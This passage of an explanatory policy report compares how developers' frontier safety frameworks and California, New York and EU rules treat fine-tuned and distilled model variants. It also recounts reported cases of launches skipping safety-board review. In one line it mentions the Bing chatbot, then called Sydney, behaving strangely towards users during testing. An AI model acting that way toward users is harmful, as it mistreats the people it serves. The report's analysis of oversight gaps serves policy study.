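The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This could help with products that another company builds, such as the parts of Microsoft's Copilot that use Claude. A contract could require the partner to tell Anthropic before fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new tools. Anthropic doesn't say that its contracts must include such a term.

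Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches anonymously and without going through the officer. At least one other person who can receive reports must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer could test whether the route to the officer works by picking a few product versions at random and asking when the officer first heard of each.

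### Google and Microsoft

The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the main decisions to councils. When tests showed that a model had reached an alert threshold, meaning it might be close to a dangerous level, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council had to approve the company's response. The rule applied to Google's models as a whole and placed no separate duty on product groups such as Search or Workspace. Because the process started with a test result, it couldn't catch a variant that nobody had tested.

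Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, leaves the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Microsoft planned to check models within scope at least every six months for gains from fine-tuning and new tools. These checks should catch a variant that has improved a lot, though possibly months after customers started using it.

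Microsoft's separate *Responsible AI Standard*, from 2022, comes closer to making product groups ask. Teams that build AI systems must write an impact assessment early in development and update it at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release. They must also refer certain sensitive uses to a central office. The standard is mainly about harm to the people a system affects, so an assessment could be complete without any test of the model's biological or cyberattack capabilities. But it makes the people who know about a change responsible for reporting it, which the safety frameworks mostly don't do.

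### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board, before either company published a safety framework. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the companies set capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" seems to include products built on a model, such as a search engine. Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4.

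Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users but, he said, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

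Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, telling the newspaper that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft reportedly soon withdrew the denial and acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4.

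Other reports support parts of Kokotajlo's account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot, then called Sydney, months before its strange behaviour became front-page news in February 2023. Semafor noted that Microsoft hadn't initially revealed the Indian test. Neither report establishes which model Microsoft used, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* states that the company tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Sam Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board.

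If Kokotajlo's account is right, the board had the authority to review the product, but nobody submitted it. The test users in India were members of the public, and they used the same model that later users would. A product group may still not think of a limited test in one country as a release, especially if the test is meant to inform the decision to release. A framework should therefore require review before the first outside user gets access, however small the test.

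A model's developer can't necessarily stop a product it knows about, either. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. Microsoft launched it anyway. The warning seems to have concerned inconsistent answers more than severe risks, but a developer with no contractual right to delay the product would face the same problem if the model had a dangerous capability.

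### Three variants and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's board also had trouble finding out which versions the joint safety board had reviewed. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman once told OpenAI's board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the joint safety board. According to Courthouse News, she said only one had. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes what is probably the same episode, in the winter of 2022, but refers to three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. It credits another director, Helen Toner, with discovering that the joint safety board had approved only one.

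Toner said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. She said on a podcast that this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working, Silicon UK reports.

Two directors who joined later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, defended Altman. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had required replacing him, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. This finding bears on whether the old board was right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it doesn't settle how many variants the joint board had reviewed.

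The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether a new version needed a review at all. The model was a faster, cheaper successor to GPT-4, which the joint board had already reviewed. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described the episode in a video deposition that a court heard in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

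Ratnam's *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that Kwon's account didn't match Altman's. When Musk's lawyers later cross-examined Altman, they cited testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Murati's evidence is stronger than Kokotajlo's in one respect, because she testified under oath about conversations she took part in. But she runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk's side had an obvious interest in making Altman look dishonest. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, although Murati didn't think so.

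People sometimes confuse the GPT-4 Turbo dispute with the Bing test. According to a news story reposted by SarkariForms, McCauley said that GPT-4 Turbo avoided a review before a launch in India. This account probably combines the two, because the Bing test took place in 2022 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023.

Both events happened before OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, so neither could have breached it. Under the current framework, the Safety Advisory Group, rather than the lawyers, would have answered Murati's question, because the group decides whether the framework covers a version when that is unclear. But Altman could still have approved the launch without the group, and the board could have reversed his decision only if it knew about it.

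Anyone who wants to skip a review should need a written exemption from the body that would have carried it out. This rule would have helped in both of OpenAI's disputes. Murati wouldn't have had to rely on one executive's account of what another had said, and the directors could have asked to see three approvals.

### The case for reviewing every variant centrally

Product groups have launch dates, and asking for a review can only delay them. If the group decides whether to ask, that decision falls to the people who lose most from a delay. Even an honest manager can get it wrong, because someone who has spent six months adapting a model for spreadsheets will naturally see it as a spreadsheet product and may never consider whether it could help with a cyberattack.

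A central body that has every group's results can also see when small changes add up. Suppose the flagship scores 40 on a cyberattack test, the warning level is 50, and each product group must refer any increase of 5 points or more over the version it started from. A coding group's version scores 44. The office group starts from that version and reaches 48. A third group connects the office version to stronger tools and gets 52. No group has to refer its version, because each added only 4 points, but the last product is 12 points above the flagship and past the warning level.

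Central reviewers are also more consistent. If ten groups each decide what counts as a significant change, the company will probably have ten standards, and the groups under the most pressure may choose the loosest.

Central review doesn't protect against pressure from the top, though. If Murati is right, the chief executive tried to skip the GPT-4 Turbo review. A reviewer whom the chief executive appoints and can overrule may catch a product manager's mistake and still be unable to stop a launch the chief executive wants.

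### The case for leaving it to product groups

The main objection to central review is the amount of work it requires. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, according to people familiar with the matter. If a company has that little time for a major model, it can't give every variant a thorough assessment.

In the earlier screening example, a company made 200 variants a year. If a full review took one team of testers three weeks, reviewing all of them would take 600 team-weeks a year, or 12 teams working 50 weeks each. Reviewing only the 13 or so that the automated tests flagged would take about 40 team-weeks, which one team could do in a year.

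Slow reviews also give groups a reason to avoid them. A manager facing a three-week review has a strong incentive to describe a change as minor. Asking causes little delay if the answer usually comes back within a day, so faster reviews can improve safety, provided they are based on actual tests.

Product groups also know things the central testers don't. The office group knows which files its assistant can open and whether the assistant can send mail without the user's approval, so it is better placed to find data leaks and can fix them faster. But it is much less likely than the central testers to have anyone who can judge whether an answer about growing a virus would help a novice.

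This suggests dividing the work by expertise. Product groups can test ordinary security and privacy themselves, and can also test refusals if the laboratory supplies the questions. Specialists should review dangerous-capability results and decide whether the parent model's assessment applies to the variant. In either case, the product group should have to disclose that the variant exists.

### A register with automatic checks

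A company could combine the two approaches by keeping a register of every variant, testing each one automatically and sending only some to the central reviewers. The product group would register a variant when it copies or distills a model, rather than when the variant is ready to launch. The table gives an example with invented limits.

| What the group records | Automatic check | Specialists review it if |
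|---|---|---|
| The parent model | Look up the parent's last full assessment | The parent is above High or within 10 points of a warning level |
| Training data and method | Run the same dangerous-capability tests on the variant and the last fully assessed model | Any score is at least 5 points higher |
| Tools and permissions | Compare them with the tools the testers used | The product has a stronger tool |
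| Safeguards | Test refusals and filters | The results are worse or a filter is missing |

Comparing each variant with the last fully assessed model would solve the problem of the three product groups. The coding version, which scores 44, would still pass on its score alone. The office version scores 48, 8 points above the flagship, so it would go to the specialists before the third group could build on it.

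A register is only useful if groups can't avoid it. The company could refuse to copy a model's weights, or to run a variant for customers, without an entry in the register. Much of what this requires may already exist. For models at High, OpenAI's security rules require strict limits on access, logs of who has used that access, and a formal process for approving changes to systems. These rules are mainly meant to protect the company's systems and weights, but the company could use the same logs to find that the office group had copied the flagship in April.

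Anthropic has a broader plan, called "eyes on everything", for when its models can automate AI research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including training that conflicts with its published principles for how its models should behave. Anthropic could also use the logs to find new variants, if it counts product fine-tuning as critical development.

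No major developer appears to have reported combining a complete register, automatic tests of every variant and fixed triggers for specialist review. OpenAI has the closest published equivalent for the tests and the escalation. Its automated tests can lead the Safety Advisory Group to ask for deeper study. Its other framework allows for lighter evaluations of updated models, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them. A product group therefore can't be sure that its variant will get one, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November could serve the same purpose if every product version has to pass them.

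A register would still miss some dangerous variants. In the earlier example, the automated tests missed an average of 0.4 a year. Having specialists review a random 5% of the variants that passed would add about nine reviews a year, but would catch one of those dangerous variants only about once in 50 years. Random reviews are therefore a poor way to find dangerous variants, but they are more useful for finding careless or misleading register entries, which are probably much more common.

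Partners are harder to include because a company that receives the weights, or fine-tunes a model through an online service, may not have to use the developer's internal register. The developer can see fine-tuning on its own servers and could register those versions automatically. If a partner holds the weights, the developer would need a contract that requires the partner to report new versions and lets the developer delay a launch until it has checked them.

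In the invented case, the office product would have gone to the specialists in April under the register, for at least two reasons: its parent was already above High in biology, and the product would have access to mail and files that the January testers didn't use. The specialists would have had about two months to run the tests and install the biology filter before the June launch.

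## How California, New York and EU rules treat modified models

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, and the frameworks mostly let it decide which variants need attention. Laws on the most capable models in California, New York and the European Union now settle some of what the frameworks leave open. The two states specify how to count the training behind a modified model and when a developer must publish a report on it. The EU also has rules on when the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing a change.

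### California counts the parent's training

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3's pre-training. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A coding model that can still answer general questions probably counts as a foundation model.

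The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A fine-tuned copy therefore inherits the full total of its parent model, even if a product group adds very little training. In the hypothetical office example, the product is a frontier model if the flagship model is one.

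Additional training can also take a model over the threshold. If the parent used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a product group adds 0.6 × 10²⁵ through reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which makes the product a frontier model even though its parent wasn't.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model has its own weights, so its compute total probably includes its own training but not that of the model it was distilled from. If so, a developer could distil a very capable coding model from a frontier model without the new model counting as a frontier model under the law.

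A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report, which can be a system card, gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

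SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. A developer could choose a 5-point rise on a cyberattack test, for example, or a much vaguer standard.

SB 53 is still stricter than a voluntary framework, because it also requires large developers to comply with what they publish. A company that had adopted the 5-point rule would break the law by ignoring it. But this requirement gives companies a reason to write vaguely. They can also change their test, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

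SB 53 requires a report but sets no tests of its own for a modified model. The report summarises the assessments that the developer's framework called for, so if the framework lets the developer rely on the parent model's results for a variant, the report may contain no new results.

Even so, the timing rule would make OpenAI's three-week delay in publishing the system card for deep research illegal today if the product counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model. But a limited trial might not count as a release, because the law excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exclusion for a test like Microsoft's in India, even though members of the public were using the product.

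### New York dropped its clause on distilled models

The first draft of New York's RAISE Act was introduced in the State Senate in March 2025. It counted a model that a developer distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself.

The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the clause but covered a distilled model only if the computation for its final training run cost more than $5 million at average cloud prices.

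If, for illustration, a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $5 million pays for 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the clause would have covered much smaller models than California's law does.

The bill also had gaps. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model that matched the larger one only at programming might not have met this definition. A weak model made for phones almost certainly wouldn't have, which seems reasonable.

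New York's final law has no clause on distillation. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one that defines a frontier model as California does. The new text also requires a report on a "substantially modified version", again without defining the phrase. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

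Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests the change may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. After the change, neither state's law specifically covers a small model distilled from a frontier model.

New York's law goes further than California's. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it decides whether a model is substantially modified. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services issue rules to implement the law, and those rules could define what counts as substantially modified.

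### When a modified model is a new model in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, explain how EU rules apply to modified models. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), a model's lifecycle includes everything the original developer does to it after the large pre-training run. Later fine-tuning by that developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, even if the original is already on sale.

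The developer's duties for the original model continue for as long as it keeps changing the model, so this does not exempt product versions. The office product is still part of the flagship, which the company has to keep assessing.

When another company modifies a model, it becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the company should use a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

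The European Commission meant this threshold to be high. Its *General FAQ* explains that companies that fine-tune models will reach it only in exceptional circumstances. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used about 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training, so an outside company would have needed almost 19 times as much to reach a third of the pre-training amount.

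The one-third test is easy to apply if the figures are available, but it is a poor measure of danger because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo much of a model's safety training at almost no cost. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an outside company that exceeds a third has to meet all the systemic-risk duties if the original model has systemic risk.

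### When the EU's Code of Practice requires an update

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, although this isn't conclusive proof. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must do for models with systemic risk.

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It also lists the available versions and describes how their risks and safeguards differ.

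The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives several examples:

- one of the conditions the developer listed has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer;
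- the way people use the model, or the products it is part of, have changed materially;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment is materially wrong.

These triggers cover much more than the rules about training computation. Connecting the hypothetical office product to customers' mail could require an update even if the company did not change its weights. The spreadsheet training could also require one, but only if it materially changed the risk.

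Before releasing a deliberate change to a model, the developer has to finish any required update and the full risk assessment behind it. This is the clearest rule in any of these laws on whether the office group needs an assessment before June. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the group would have to involve the testers by early May.

A developer doing a full assessment can reuse any parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For example, it might keep the January biology results but redo the cyberattack tests. The Code also requires tests to match the tools and software the developer expects people to use with the model, so tests in a chat window wouldn't be enough for an assistant that can run scripts.

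Between full assessments, developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they describe and justify in their frameworks. A trigger could depend on the date, the amount of training, the number of users or the tools a model can access. If the results are worrying, the developer widens the assessment or runs a full one. A company could set a trigger for whenever a product group copies a model. To protect unreleased weights, the Code already calls for a registry of every device and location that stores them, which could help detect such copies.

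Developers also have to give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed, if they plan to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk they have identified.

### How a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer

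This status lets a developer do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The developer applies for each risk separately, so a model can qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattack risk.

1. The developer chooses a safe reference model. Either the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the AI Office has its report.

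2. The developer checks that it knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.

3. It confirms that it has no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

4. It identifies the new model's risks and checks that it can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.

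5. It runs up-to-date lightweight benchmarks on the new model. Every relevant score has to be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a small rise in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.

6. It checks for any other difference, for instance in tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

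The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors or gaps in its knowledge. It then explains in the Model Report how the new model meets the conditions.

Requiring that no relevant score be higher than the parent model's avoids the problem with averages. In the earlier hypothetical example, the programming version could qualify for biology if it met the other conditions, but it would fail for cyberattack because it scored higher than its parent there.

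For each risk where a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers may also be exempt from publishing summaries of their reports on such models. They still have to run the benchmarks.

The choice of reference model is a weakness, because a developer can use a model that was on sale before July 2025 even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. Using such a model is fairly cautious for OpenAI, since none of its releases had yet reached High in biology. But Anthropic could use Claude Opus 4, which already needed Level 3 protections.

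Small increases in capability could also add up. A similarly safe model that completes its own full assessment can apparently become the reference for the next model, which may be slightly more capable again. Each model still needs an acceptable assessment of its own, but outside evaluators may never have tested any of the later ones.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped, which is a long time for a product already on sale.

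### OpenAI's version of the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) turns these rules into company policy. Its update rules apply only to models under the EU's AI Act and follow the Code closely, but several of the differences would make it easier not to update a report.

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Capabilities, tendencies or access change materially | Capabilities change materially through further post-training, as an example |
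| New products | Use or integrations change materially | Use or integrations materially increase risk |
| Six-monthly update: unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed | Capabilities haven't materially changed |
| Six-monthly update: replacement | The developer will release a more capable model within a month | OpenAI plans to do so |
| Six-monthly update: similarly safe model | Similarly safe or safer for every identified risk | Similarly safe or safer under the Code |
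| Lighter evaluations | At suitable trigger points throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The Code and OpenAI differ over unchanged models, and this matters most for product versions. For example, a model that gained access to users' files without becoming more capable wouldn't qualify for the Code's exception but could qualify for OpenAI's.

OpenAI also promises to update a report "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", but doesn't repeat the Code's rule that the update must come before a deliberate change goes on sale. The published document only summarizes OpenAI's framework for the EU, so the full version may include the rule. If OpenAI follows the Code, it has to meet that deadline either way.

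The gap is harder to explain under California law. OpenAI designates the same document as its SB 53 framework, but the document gives no test for when a model is substantially modified. The closest it comes is a provision that releasing an updated model may lead to a lighter evaluation. OpenAI could point to the phrase "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" in its *Preparedness Framework*, but SB 53 seems to require the framework published under that law to explain how OpenAI decides that a model is substantially modified.

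### One coding model under all three laws

Suppose a company trains a flagship model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It then pre-trains a smaller model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 0.2 × 10²⁵ to distil the flagship's programming ability into it. Another group makes a coding version of the flagship by fine-tuning a copy with 0.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | Distilled model | Fine-tuned copy |
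|---|---|---|
| New training | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total in California and New York | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.03 × 10²⁶ |
| California | No report required | Report if substantially modified |
| New York, from 2027 | No report required | Report if substantially modified |
| EU | New model, so full assessment and report before release | Same model, so updated assessment and report before release if the change materially undermines the old case |

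California and New York treat the fine-tuned copy as a frontier model but not the distilled model, even though the distilled model took seven times as much new training compute. The distilled model's total is 22% of the states' threshold because they don't count the compute used to train its teacher. If they did, the total would be far above the threshold.

New York's earlier bill might have covered the distilled model. At the prices used above, all of the model's training would cost about $31 million, but the bill counted only the "final training run". If that meant the distillation stage alone, the cost would be about $2.8 million, which is too low for the bill to apply.

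Under EU rules, the distilled model is probably a separate model with its own lifecycle, because it has its own large pre-training run. Its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so it is presumed to have systemic risk. The company could use the flagship as a safe reference model, but it can't simply treat the flagship's assessment as an earlier assessment of the same model.

Suppose the student scores 38 on a cyberattack test and the flagship scores 40. The student meets the benchmark condition for that risk, provided it does no better than the flagship on any other relevant cyberattack test. But the Code lists scalability as a possible source of risk. If the student is much cheaper to run, the company would also have to consider whether that makes it materially more dangerous despite its lower score.

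If the same student had needed only 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have fallen below the EU's presumption threshold too, and none of the thresholds would have applied, regardless of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could still apply, because it doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold.

Who trains the fine-tuned copy also matters. If the original developer does, it may have to update its report before release. If a customer makes the same copy, the added 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 1% of the flagship's training compute, far below the one-third threshold, so the customer doesn't become the provider of a new model. The original developer still has to consider fine-tuning when it tests its safeguards, but possibly nobody has to report on that version.

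### Enforcement and official guidance

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The office neither confirmed nor denied investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so its response didn't settle what OpenAI's framework had required.

California can penalize a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. New York's final law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

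OpenAI argued that its framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false or misleading statements, not to the duty to follow a framework. Good faith might therefore protect OpenAI's account of what it had done without excusing a missing safeguard. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

A similar complaint could be harder to bring now. OpenAI designates its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework SB 53 requires, and says the *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes beyond the law. If a commitment about a variant appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could argue that breaking it doesn't violate SB 53. The ban on misleading statements about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would still apply.

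The European Commission's guidelines and FAQ are the most detailed official guidance on modified models. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of "frontier model" by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a model is covered and whether outsiders can check. It could recommend covering distilled models, but SB 53 doesn't require it to define "substantially modified". New York's new office could define the term once the state's law takes effect, and developers that operate in both states might then use that definition in California too.
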